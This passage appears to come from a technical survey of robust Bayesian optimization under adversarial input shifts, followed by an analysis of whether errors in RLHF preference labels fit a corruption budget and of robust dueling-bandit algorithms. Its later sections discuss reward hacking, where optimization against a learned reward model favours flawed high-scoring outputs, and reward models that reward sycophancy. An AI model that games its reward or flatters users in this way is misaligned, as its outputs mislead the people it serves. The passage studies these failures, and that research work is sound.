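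2. If the adversary's shift is at most $\varepsilon_\tau$, it therefore lands on an input whose upper bound is at least $\tau$.
3. The shortfall $\tau-f(x_t)$ is then at most the width of the confidence interval at $x_t$, which is $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$.

StableOpt has to query the weak point near its candidate itself. Here the learner doesn't need to, because whenever the adversary shifts an input to a damaging point, the learner gets a reading at that point.

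Both algorithms assume that some input reaches $\tau$. Their guarantees differ in what they require of the adversary.

| Algorithm | Condition on the shifts | Lenient regret | Robust satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdveRS-1 | none | $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+B\sum_t\varepsilon_t$ | $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ |
| AdveRS-2 | $\varepsilon_t\le\varepsilon_\tau$ in every round | $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ |

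The term $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ has the same order as the GP-UCB bound, so it is sublinear whenever that bound is. With $\beta_T=3$, $\gamma_T=5$ and $T=10{,}000$, it is about 0.27 per round. The additional term for AdveRS-1 grows with the size of the shifts, and its per-round average does not shrink to zero as $T$ grows. It uses the distances from the norm-bound inequality, so under the SE kernel with $B=1$, shifts of 0.3 length-scales add about 0.3 per round.

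No algorithm can avoid a term of this kind in general. If $f(x)=x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and $\tau=1$, an adversary who always shifts the input down by $\varepsilon$ causes a shortfall of at least $\varepsilon$ in every round. This is consistent with the bound for AdveRS-2, because the critical radius at $\tau=1$ is zero. A higher threshold makes the condition on the adversary harder to meet, and AdveRS-2 has no guarantee when the condition fails.

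During optimization, the learner can use the lower confidence bounds to compute a perturbation radius within which the chosen input still meets the threshold $\tau$ with high probability. If $\tau$ might be unattainable, the learner can keep it below the highest lower confidence bound.

### Where the new methods beat StableOpt

The first test used a modified version of the two-variable polynomial from the StableOpt paper, with threshold $\tau=-10$. Saday and colleagues ran StableOpt with the correct radius, half that radius and four times that radius. With shifts of up to 0.5, which the best input could withstand, AdveRS-2 had sublinear lenient regret, while StableOpt had linear regret when its radius was wrong. AdveRS-1 did not always reach the threshold but beat StableOpt when StableOpt's radius was wrong. With shifts of up to 1.5, no input could guarantee reaching the threshold and every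 method had linear regret, but the version with $p=2$ did best.

Another test on this function used normally distributed shifts and varied both parameters. The table gives the average lenient regret for some settings.

| Method | $\tau=-30$ | $\tau=-10$ | $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdveRS-1 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 12.81 |
| AdveRS-2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| StableOpt, radius 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
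| StableOpt, radius 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 15.68 |
| StableOpt, radius 1.52 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 18.24 |

AdveRS-2 had the lowest regret at all five thresholds tested. StableOpt's regret was 4% to 39% higher when it used the best radius for each threshold, and AdveRS-1 did worse than that at every threshold. The best radius ranged from 1.52 at the lowest threshold to 0.10 at the highest, so the main advantage of AdveRS-2 is that it doesn't require finding a radius. The measure also favours the new methods because, unlike StableOpt, they are given $\tau$.

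The medical test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The learner chose an insulin dose of 0 to 15 units before a meal, based on the patient's estimate of the meal's carbohydrates, to keep blood glucose after the meal near a target. The estimate had a random error with a standard deviation equivalent to about two slices of bread. StableOpt did best when its radius equalled this standard deviation. Both new methods beat StableOpt when the radius was badly chosen, and no method had sublinear regret. Saday and colleagues argue that a clinician can choose a glucose target more easily than a radius. This is plausible, but a clinic with records of past meals could also estimate the size of the errors.

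A third test tuned four parameters of a controller that balances an inverted pendulum. AdveRS-2 beat StableOpt in this test even when StableOpt had the correct radius, but AdveRS-1 had linear regret.

### Unknown shifts after an exact search

Kinnunen and colleagues keep the critical radius as the objective for problems like the cake recipe, where the inputs are exact during the search. They also doubt that a learner whose queries are perturbed would know exactly which inputs were evaluated, as AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2 require.

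Their method draws random functions from the GP posterior and finds the input with the largest critical radius in each. It then queries the point that should reveal the most about that input and its radius. Most queries fall near the edge of the acceptable region, because the edge determines the radius. The method often recommends an input it has never evaluated.

A comparison of the new method with AdveRS-2 covered five problems at two thresholds each, with 20 queries per input dimension. The new method's error in the recommended radius was lower than or equal to that of AdveRS-2 in seven of the ten cases. AdveRS-2 was given the optimal radius in advance, but it received random shifts during the search, so many of its queries landed well inside the acceptable region, where they revealed little. An ordinary optimizer was more efficient than the new method on a six-dimensional problem when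 the threshold was close to the maximum, because the few acceptable inputs all lay around the maximum. The new method has no regret bound. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) also chooses queries to learn about the robust decision rather than the function as a whole.

Christianson and Gramacy keep the worst-case objective but let the user give a range for the shift size $\varepsilon$ instead of a single value. Their rule either averages the expected improvement over all sizes from zero to a maximum or draws one size at random in each round. Always using the maximum worked much worse when the true size was smaller. On their test functions, averaging and random draws did about as well as knowing the true size, and sometimes better. The resulting queries cover several shift sizes, so the user can choose one after the search.

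All versions of this method beat StableOpt on a robot-pushing task with three parameters, and the results were close with four. However, the comparison puts StableOpt at a disadvantage. StableOpt queries the weak points around its candidates, and Christianson and Gramacy made it recommend one of those points because they think it is a mistake to recommend an untried input.

### An adversary who picks a distribution

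Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, study a function $f(x,c)$ of a design $x$ and a context $c$, such as the weather, that the designer cannot control in use. The adversary chooses the distribution of $c$, but it must stay within distance $\varepsilon$ of a known reference distribution $P$. The objective is

$$\max_x\ \min_{Q:\,d(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,f(x,c).$$

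With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary expected value, and with a large enough $\varepsilon$ it is the worst case. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the expected values under $P$ and $Q$ of any function of $c$ with RKHS norm at most 1. Moving a probability of $m$ from one context to an unrelated one gives a distance of $\sqrt2\,m$.

Suppose storms have a 10% probability under the reference distribution and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.14, which lets the adversary raise that probability to 20%.

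| Design | Calm | Storm | Mean, 10% storms | Mean, 20% storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Design A has the best expected value under the reference distribution, and C has the best worst case. The distributionally robust choice is B.

The algorithm, DRBO, computes upper confidence bounds for every design and context. For each design it finds the permitted distribution that makes the average upper bound lowest, and it then picks the design for which this average is highest. Kirschner and colleagues prove three regret bounds for three ways in which contexts may arise:

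- If the environment chooses any permitted distribution in each round, the regret is of order $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\sum_t\varepsilon_t$, which is linear for a fixed $\varepsilon$. In the example, a learner that never meets a storm during the search cannot discover that A fails in one.
- If contexts come from one fixed but unknown distribution, the learner can use the observed frequencies as the reference and shrink $\varepsilon$ like $1/\sqrt t$. The regret is then sublinear.
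- If the learner has a simulator and can set the context itself, it tests the design in the context it is most uncertain about. The term with $\varepsilon$ disappears, and the rate is the same as for GP-UCB.

The second setting provides a way to choose $\varepsilon$, but the choice is conservative. After 100 observed contexts and with a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a radius of 0.44. In the storm example, the adversary could still move a probability of 0.31 from calm to storm, although the standard error of the observed storm frequency would be only about 0.03.

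Kirschner and colleagues tested DRBO on a year of hourly wind-power data. The supplier promised an amount of energy for the next hour, earned 1 per unit delivered as promised and 0.1 per unit of surplus, and paid 5 per unit of shortfall. The reference distribution came from the previous 48 hours of data. StableOpt was too conservative to do well on either revenue or robust regret, and an optimizer that assumed the reference distribution was correct had linear robust regret. StableOpt's allowed set of contexts was makeshift, as Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge, because a distance between distributions does not translate into a range of wind speeds or power levels.

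DRBO solves an optimization problem whose size is the number of contexts, so it is suitable only when there are few of them. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022) uses other distances for which the inner problem has an exact solution, which greatly reduces the computation in each round. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) extends the approach to continuous contexts.

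### Random shifts with a known distribution

If the shifts are random and the designer knows their distribution, a natural objective is the average value $\mathbb{E}\,f(x+\delta)$. *Unscented Bayesian Optimization for Safe Robot Grasping* (Nogueira, Martinez-Cantin and colleagues, 2016) approximates this average for Gaussian shifts with a weighted sum over $2d+1$ points, placed at $x$ and on either side of it along each coordinate. In one dimension, under one standard weighting, the sum is the mean of the values one standard deviation to the left and right of $x$. For the two peaks in the first section, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, this mean is higher at the broad peak (0.6) than at the narrow one (0.2).

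Their method applies this sum to the expected improvement when choosing queries, and to the GP's predictions when choosing the final recommendation. It needs no extra evaluations of $f$. They simulated a robot hand grasping household objects and executed each method's best grasp repeatedly with random positioning errors.

| Object | Mean quality, standard | Mean quality, unscented | Worst quality, standard | Worst quality, unscented |
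|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.550 | 0.567 | 0.390 | 0.430 |
| Mug | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Glass | 0.421 | 0.452 | 0.080 | 0.252 |
| Drill | 0.101 | 0.108 | 0.050 | 0.068 |

The gain is mostly in the bad outcomes. The average hardly changes, and for the mug it is slightly lower.

Beland and Nair (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization Under Uncertainty*, allow any known noise distribution. Averaging is linear, so if $f$ follows a GP, its average over the shifts does too. The learner can therefore directly compute the average's mean and variance and apply a standard query rule. Their method also handles constraints that must hold with a given probability. On the Branin function, which has three equally good minima, adding uniformly distributed shifts leaves a single best input. *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses the same kind of model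 but chooses queries by how much information they provide. Neither Nogueira and colleagues nor Beland and Nair prove a regret bound.

The input with the best average value under random shifts can still have a bad worst case. In the seven-point example, suppose that input 2 has value 8 instead of 5 and that each shift is equally likely to be one step left, one step right or zero. Input 3 then has the best average, $11/3$, but its value is 0 when the shift is zero. Input 5 has a lower average of 3, but its value never falls below 3 under these shifts.

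These methods assume exact inputs during the search. *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) considers the case where queries during the search are also shifted at random, and the learner knows only a distribution for where each one landed. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) shows that when such errors are ignored, an ordinary GP's intervals can contain the true function less often than they should.

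If an adversary chooses the unseen shifts, the learner can treat each one as an observation error of at most $B$ times the kernel distance between the intended and shifted inputs, and widen its bounds as EC-GP-UCB does. The regret at the intended inputs then has an extra term that grows linearly with $T$. With $B=1$, $\gamma_T=5$ and the SE kernel, shifts of a hundredth of a length-scale add at most about 0.09 per round. Shifts of 0.3 length-scales raise the extra term to about 2.7 per round, more than the full range of a function between $-1$ and $1$.

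## Whether errors in human preference labels fit a corruption budget

Developers of language models also have to learn from unreliable observations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show annotators a prompt with two outputs and record which output each annotator prefers. They fit a reward model to these preference labels, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The guarantees for corrupted observations could help with careless, dishonest or biased labels if the total error stayed below a known corruption budget $C$.

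### Mapping labels onto the corruption model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each output a reward $r$ and assumes that an annotator prefers output A to output B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training fits the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. These probabilities depend only on differences between the rewards of outputs for the same prompt, so adding the same number to all of those rewards changes nothing.

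The label is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B, so it has the form $f(x_t)+z_t+c_t$ from the first section.

| Corruption model | Preference labels |
|---|---|
| Input $x_t$ | A prompt with two outputs, A and B |
| True function $f(x_t)$ | The probability that an honest annotator prefers A |
| Noise $z_t$ | The honest label minus that probability, which averages to zero |
| Corruption $c_t$ | 1 or −1 if somebody flipped the label, otherwise 0 |
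| Budget $C$ | The number of flipped labels |

If B is a fixed reference output, the best A maximizes $f$. Each flipped label is one unit of corruption, so the corruption budget $C$ equals the corruption count $T_c$.

An annotator can also favor one output without flipping labels outright. Suppose an honest annotator would choose A with probability 0.6 and a biased one chooses it with probability 0.7. The biased labels have the same distribution as honest labels with a quarter of the B choices changed to A, so the bias uses 0.1 units of the budget per label on average.

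### Disagreement that the formula already expects

When two outputs differ in reward by 1, an honest annotator picks the better one 73% of the time. The other 27% of labels are noise and don't count against the corruption budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with this kind of noise, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions although nobody had falsified any. The scaling trend the paper predicts was still visible, with a slightly looser fit.

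Agreement rates between annotators are therefore weak evidence about corruption. If an annotator picks the better output with probability 0.8, two independent judgments of the same pair agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same rate of agreement between first and second choices when 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. The rate was 59% for pairs where they had first reported only a slight preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), recruited participants agreed 56% of the time with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. With a suitable probability in place of 0.8, the formula gives each of these rates even if no labels are corrupted.

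Some disagreement comes from the task itself. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75% when the instructions were improved.

Differences in taste fit the formula less well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which output was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. Differing preferences about the amount of detail played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, and mistakes in the outputs in only 14% and 24%. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the short answer to a question and 40% always prefer the long one. The formula fits the pooled labels with a probability of 0.6, but nobody has made an error, and a group of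 annotators with a different split would give a different reward.

### Careless and AI-generated labels

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic detector of suspicious labels on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
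| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The detector cannot distinguish false labels from honest minority opinions, so these figures are not corruption rates. The two highest are also not far above the 33.6% that random noise alone produced in the simulation.

Direct checks on annotators find a lot of careless work, at rates that vary by task and platform. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers in a separate language task.

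Annotators may also hand the work to an AI. In surveys run in mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that the share of respondents with suspected AI-written answers ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*). *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for fully automated respondents among 5,200 participants and found 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. Both studies concern surveys, and a preference label can be a single click, which leaves less evidence of AI use than a written answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies supplying paid specialists to OpenAI as contractors have dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work.

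AI-generated labels are more uniform than human ones. In a sample of 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed almost 80% of the time and AI annotators more than 90%. Uniform labels contain less random noise, but any mistakes are more likely to be shared. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to AI-generated preferences and found that the model rewarded sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions), even though the AI had followed written principles that discourage it. Having people review AI suggestions does not remove the problem. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, crowdworkers who saw AI suggestions shifted their labels toward the AI's distribution.

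### A taste that most annotators share

People are also more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, according to an earlier analysis of human preference data cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. The models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favored agreeable answers about as much, which suggests that they learned to favor agreement from the labels. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) were sycophantic, although the four newer ones were much less so.

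Suppose an accurate short answer deserves a reward of 1 and a padded long answer 0.5, but annotators add 1 to the long answer's reward for its length, raising it to 1.5. They would choose the short answer with probability 0.38, whereas unbiased annotators would choose it with probability 0.62. The bias uses about 0.24 units of the corruption budget per label, or more than 24,000 over 100,000 such comparisons. No test of fit can reveal the bias, because the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly with a reward that includes length. More labels only increase the reward model's confidence that the long answer is better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that if annotators favour agreement, the learned reward does too, even with unlimited data.

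Comparing outputs cannot cancel this bias, because the bias depends on the output. Most real pairs are less extreme than this example. When *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) altered part of HH-RLHF to favour longer answers, it flipped 6.56% of the labels. A similar change to favour sycophantic answers flipped 4.17%. For 100,000 labels, these rates correspond to corruption budgets of 6,560 and 4,170 flipped labels.

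### What a one percent error rate does to the bounds

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels and somebody has falsified 1% of them, so $C=1{,}000$. The next table divides each corruption term by $T$ and sets all constants to 1. The function $f$ is a probability, so the regret per label is at most 1, and a value of 1 or more in the table means the bound guarantees nothing.

| Corruption term | $\gamma_T=5$ | $\gamma_T=22$ | $\gamma_T=100$ |
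|---|---|---|---|
| RGP-UCB, $C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | 7.1 | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| RGP-PE as published, $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | 0.11 | 1.03 | 10 |
| RGP-PE with the tighter count, $C\gamma_T$ | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |

The RGP-UCB bound is useless in every column. At $\gamma_T=5$, it can tolerate at most 141 flipped labels, or 0.14%. The published RGP-PE bound fails once $\gamma_T$ exceeds about 22. With a linear kernel, $\lambda=1$ and feature vectors of length at most 1, the maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ is $\tfrac d2\ln(1+T/d)$, which is already above 22 with five features.

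Reward models use far more features than that. The one in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* adds a linear layer to the language model Llama-3-8B, so its reward is linear in 4,096 features. With the language model's features held fixed, $\gamma_T$ can reach about 6,600, and one flipped label then makes the published RGP-PE term exceed $T$. Real outputs vary mainly along fewer directions, so the information gained in practice is lower. But a better algorithm could not fix the worst case, because the lower bound for linear rewards is of order $dC$, where $d$ is the number of features.

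More data do not help if the error rate stays the same. At an error rate of $\rho$, the budget is $C=\rho T$, and the RGP-UCB term per label becomes $\rho\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. If $\rho=1\%$ and $\gamma_T$ stays at 5, the RGP-UCB term rises from 2.2 at 10,000 labels to 22 at a million, while the RGP-PE term stays at 0.11.

### Random flips and targeted flips

The corruption budget is much too pessimistic for errors that occur at random. If each label flips with probability $\rho$, the chance that the recorded label favours A becomes

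$$\rho+(1-2\rho)f(x).$$

For any $\rho$ below one half, this probability is still above 0.5 exactly when $f(x)$ is. With 20% flips, a true probability of 0.73 becomes 0.64. The preferred output's margin over one half shrinks to 60% of what it was, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect it. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) therefore models flipped labels as a fixed fraction below one half instead of as a fixed total. According to the paper, more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be noisy. That much noise would make every bound in the table above useless.

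Pan and colleagues argue that the error probability varies between inputs because ambiguous or complex prompts cause more mistakes. Errors on a single pair are still harmless if they are equally likely in both directions and their rate stays below one half. Across pairs, varying rates shrink some differences more than others and can distort the fitted rewards. A bias toward longer outputs is more harmful because all its errors favour length. The corruption model allows such errors, since its adversary may choose which labels to flip, but it limits their total, and the total from a bias that affects every label grows with the number of labels.

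### Who could supply the bound

The corruption budget best describes a few malicious people. Cox interviewed a contractor who, while training models for various AI companies, sometimes chose outputs at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. Suppose 1,000 annotators provide 100 labels each, and three of them always record the opposite of their honest judgment. Those three flip 300 labels in total, or would flip about 150 if they tossed a coin instead. A developer who caps every annotator at 100 labels and is confident that at most three are malicious can set $C=300$ without knowing who they are. At $\gamma_T=5$, the RGP-PE term is then about 0.03 per label, although the RGP-UCB term is still above 2.

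The bound requires the number of saboteurs to stay fixed as the dataset grows. If they make up a constant share of new recruits, $C$ again grows in proportion to $T$. An internal document that Cox obtained describes projects with more than ten thousand contractors.

Nobody has a reliable bound for other kinds of error. Xu and Malkin point out that language models can pass typical attention checks, perhaps better than people can. Under the contractors' instructions, reviewers may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Software bugs can also corrupt labels on a large scale. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback whose correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, almost fifty times as many as a developer who assumed a 1% error rate would have allowed for. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand, months after release.

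### Smoothness and the choice of queries

The guarantees also assume that similar inputs have similar true values. For text, similarity is usually measured between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each passage. Pan and colleagues' theory likewise assumes that the reward model changes smoothly with the embedding. But changing one digit can turn a correct calculation into a wrong one. If two such outputs have true values that differ by 1, the inequality from the norm bound requires $B$ to be at least 7 when their kernel value is 0.99, and at least 70 when it is 0.9999. A function with many such jumps therefore needs wide confidence bounds even with clean labels.

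Robust algorithms also depend on choosing their own queries. RGP-PE dilutes false readings by querying each selected input many times, whereas Wu notes that RLHF usually relies on one annotation per pair, so only labels on similar pairs can outweigh a false one. Developers often collect the labels before training, so the learner cannot query an uncertain input again. In iterated RLHF, they collect new labels on the latest model's outputs, which is closer to the setting of the theory. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to correct a reward model before optimizing against it, and finds that the choice of which outputs to label governs the regret.

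The RGP-UCB lemma holds for any set of inputs, including a dataset that someone else chose, so the widened confidence bounds would still be valid if $C$ were known. But the bounds stay wide wherever the dataset has few labels, and the regret proof no longer works because it needs the learner to query uncertain inputs.

### When there may be no preference to corrupt

We can count corrupted labels only if each label has a true value to compare it with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels have no such value. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

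Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often the same person rated the outputs of two similar prompts at least 15 points apart. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator did so in 56% of their pairs. The rate over all 683 pairs was only 20%, so annotators with many pairs must have been more consistent than the typical one. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of this link may come from the rating scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

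People may not notice when someone changes their label. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

Ghafouri and colleagues still accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable views, and that choosing A in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference for A. But the corruption budget depends on how the true function is defined. If it is the probability that this pool of annotators chooses A under these instructions, the taste for length in the earlier example is part of the true function and $C=0$. If it is what the same people would choose after careful reflection, $C$ is more than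 24,000, and nobody has measured it directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from carefully curated labels, concluded that some preferences are inherently ill-defined even under structured protocols.

### Exploiting a reward model trained on clean labels

A reward model can be unsafe to optimize even when the corruption budget is zero. In 2023, Gao and colleagues replaced human annotators with a fixed reference reward model, so the labels contained no human error. They trained new reward models on these labels and optimized against them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the result as a gap between the optimized reward model's score and the reference model's score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this pattern has been consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

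An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A chatbot has three possible outputs with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which it produces with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for a feature that only the third output has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it agrees with clean labels on most pairs. But a developer who samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward will keep the third, which is the worst, whenever it appears.

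| Outputs sampled | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

A little selection helps because it favours the best common output over the second best. With more selection, the rare output appears in most samples and is chosen.

With only three outputs, a few more clean labels would correct the reward, but a real chatbot has an enormous number of possible outputs. A kind of output that appears once in 100,000 would occur about twice in 100,000 pairs, so its reward depends almost entirely on extrapolation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a model can predict existing labels well and still be unreliable in the regions that optimization moves toward.

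Correcting one known bias can also expose another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. A budget that covered only label errors about length would not have accounted for this failure.

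### Why this search is not a small input perturbation

An RLHF optimizer that finds a bad but high-scoring output differs from the adversary in StableOpt, although both can lead to bad results. The adversary acts after the learner has chosen an input, can move that input by at most $\varepsilon$, and minimizes the true value. The RLHF optimizer chooses the output itself, searches all possible outputs, and maximizes the learned reward.

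Developers do usually limit how far training can move the chatbot, by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its original behaviour. No value of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to that limit, because the divergence measures changes in probability rather than distance between outputs. In the example, always producing the rare output gives a divergence of $\ln 50$, about 3.9, whether its text is almost identical to a common output or completely different.

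A max-min objective would also address a different problem from label error. It rejects outputs whose score drops after a small change, but a long, flattering answer is still long and flattering after someone edits a few words. If the reward model overrates all such answers, they form a broad peak in the learned reward, which is the kind of peak that StableOpt favors. Input perturbation better describes a user rewording a prompt or an editor making small changes to a finished output.

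## Learning reward models from corrupted preferences

Several algorithms learn a reward from preference labels when a limited number or share of the labels are false. Some choose which outputs to compare, as in Bayesian optimization. Others use an existing dataset, which is more common in language-model training.

### Choosing pairs while an adversary flips labels

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one won. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a version where the options are outputs for a given prompt. An honest label favors output $a$ over output $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function such as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward $r$ is linear in $d$ known features, with a weight vector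 of length at most $B$. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the honest label, and can flip at most $C$ labels in total. Regret counts the reward shortfall of both chosen outputs.

Their algorithm, RCDB, uses the weighting scheme of He and colleagues described earlier, applied to differences between outputs. Let $\phi_t$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs in round $t$, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over all possible reward differences. The uncertainty about the pair and the weight of its label are

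$$u_t=\sqrt{\phi_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi_t},\qquad w_t=\min\{1,\ \alpha/u_t\},\qquad \Sigma_t=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{i<t}w_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

A label on a poorly explored comparison gets a low weight because there is little other data to correct an error in it. As in the linear case, $C$ flipped labels can shift an estimated reward difference by at most $\alpha C$ times its uncertainty. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt d/(C\sqrt\kappa)$ keeps $\alpha C$ at $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$ for every $C$.

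For $d=10$, $B=1$, $C=20$ and the logistic function, $\kappa$ is about 0.105 and $\alpha$ about 0.49. With $\lambda=1$, the first label on a pair whose feature difference has length 1 gets a weight of about one half. After about 40 comparisons along the same direction, the uncertainty has halved and further labels get full weight. With $C=200$, the first label would get a weight of only one twentieth.

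When choosing a pair, RCDB adds the estimated rewards of the two outputs to a bonus proportional to $u_t$. It therefore prefers two good outputs whose relative quality is still uncertain. The regret of a round is at most of order $\sqrt{d/\kappa}\,u_t$, and the proof bounds the sum of the uncertainties in two parts:

- In rounds with full weight, the squares $u_t^2$ add up to at most order $d/\kappa$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of $u_t$ to order $\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$.
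- In rounds with reduced weight, $u_t=w_tu_t^2/\alpha$. The terms $w_tu_t^2$ also add up to at most order $d/\kappa$, so the sum of $u_t$ is at most of order $d/(\kappa\alpha)$.

Multiplying both parts by $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$ and substituting $\alpha$ gives, up to logarithmic factors,

$$R_T\lesssim\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa}.$$

If $C$ is unknown, the learner can use a guess $\bar C$ instead, as in the linear case, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true number of flips exceeds $\bar C$.

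Di and colleagues report that earlier algorithms for a finite list of $K$ options did not require a value for $C$, and that the best of them has a corruption term of order $C$ alone. The adversary in that earlier work must corrupt comparisons before the learner chooses a pair, so it is weaker than the one RCDB faces.

### Why lopsided comparisons amplify a flip

The factor $1/\kappa$ arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat when one output almost always wins, so a false label there changes the estimated reward difference more. Suppose 100 people compare the same two outputs. If 50 choose A, flipping one label from B to A changes the estimate from 0 to $\ln(51/49)=0.04$. If 98 choose A, flipping one label from A to B changes the estimate from $\ln(98/2)=3.89$ to $\ln(97/3)=3.48$, which is about ten times as large a change.

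For the logistic function, $1/\kappa$ is about 4 if all reward differences are close to zero, 57 if they can reach 4, and 405 if they can reach 6. It grows exponentially with the range of rewards the learner allows.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$, which matches their upper bound. However, the proof uses a function $\sigma$ that has slope $\kappa$ even for two equally good outputs. The logistic function is steepest there, with a slope of 1/4, and a successful learner increasingly compares good outputs with each other. Their second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope at each chosen pair and achieves

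$$dB^{3/2}\sqrt T+\frac{dBC}{\kappa}+d^2B^2\Big(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac B\kappa\Big),$$

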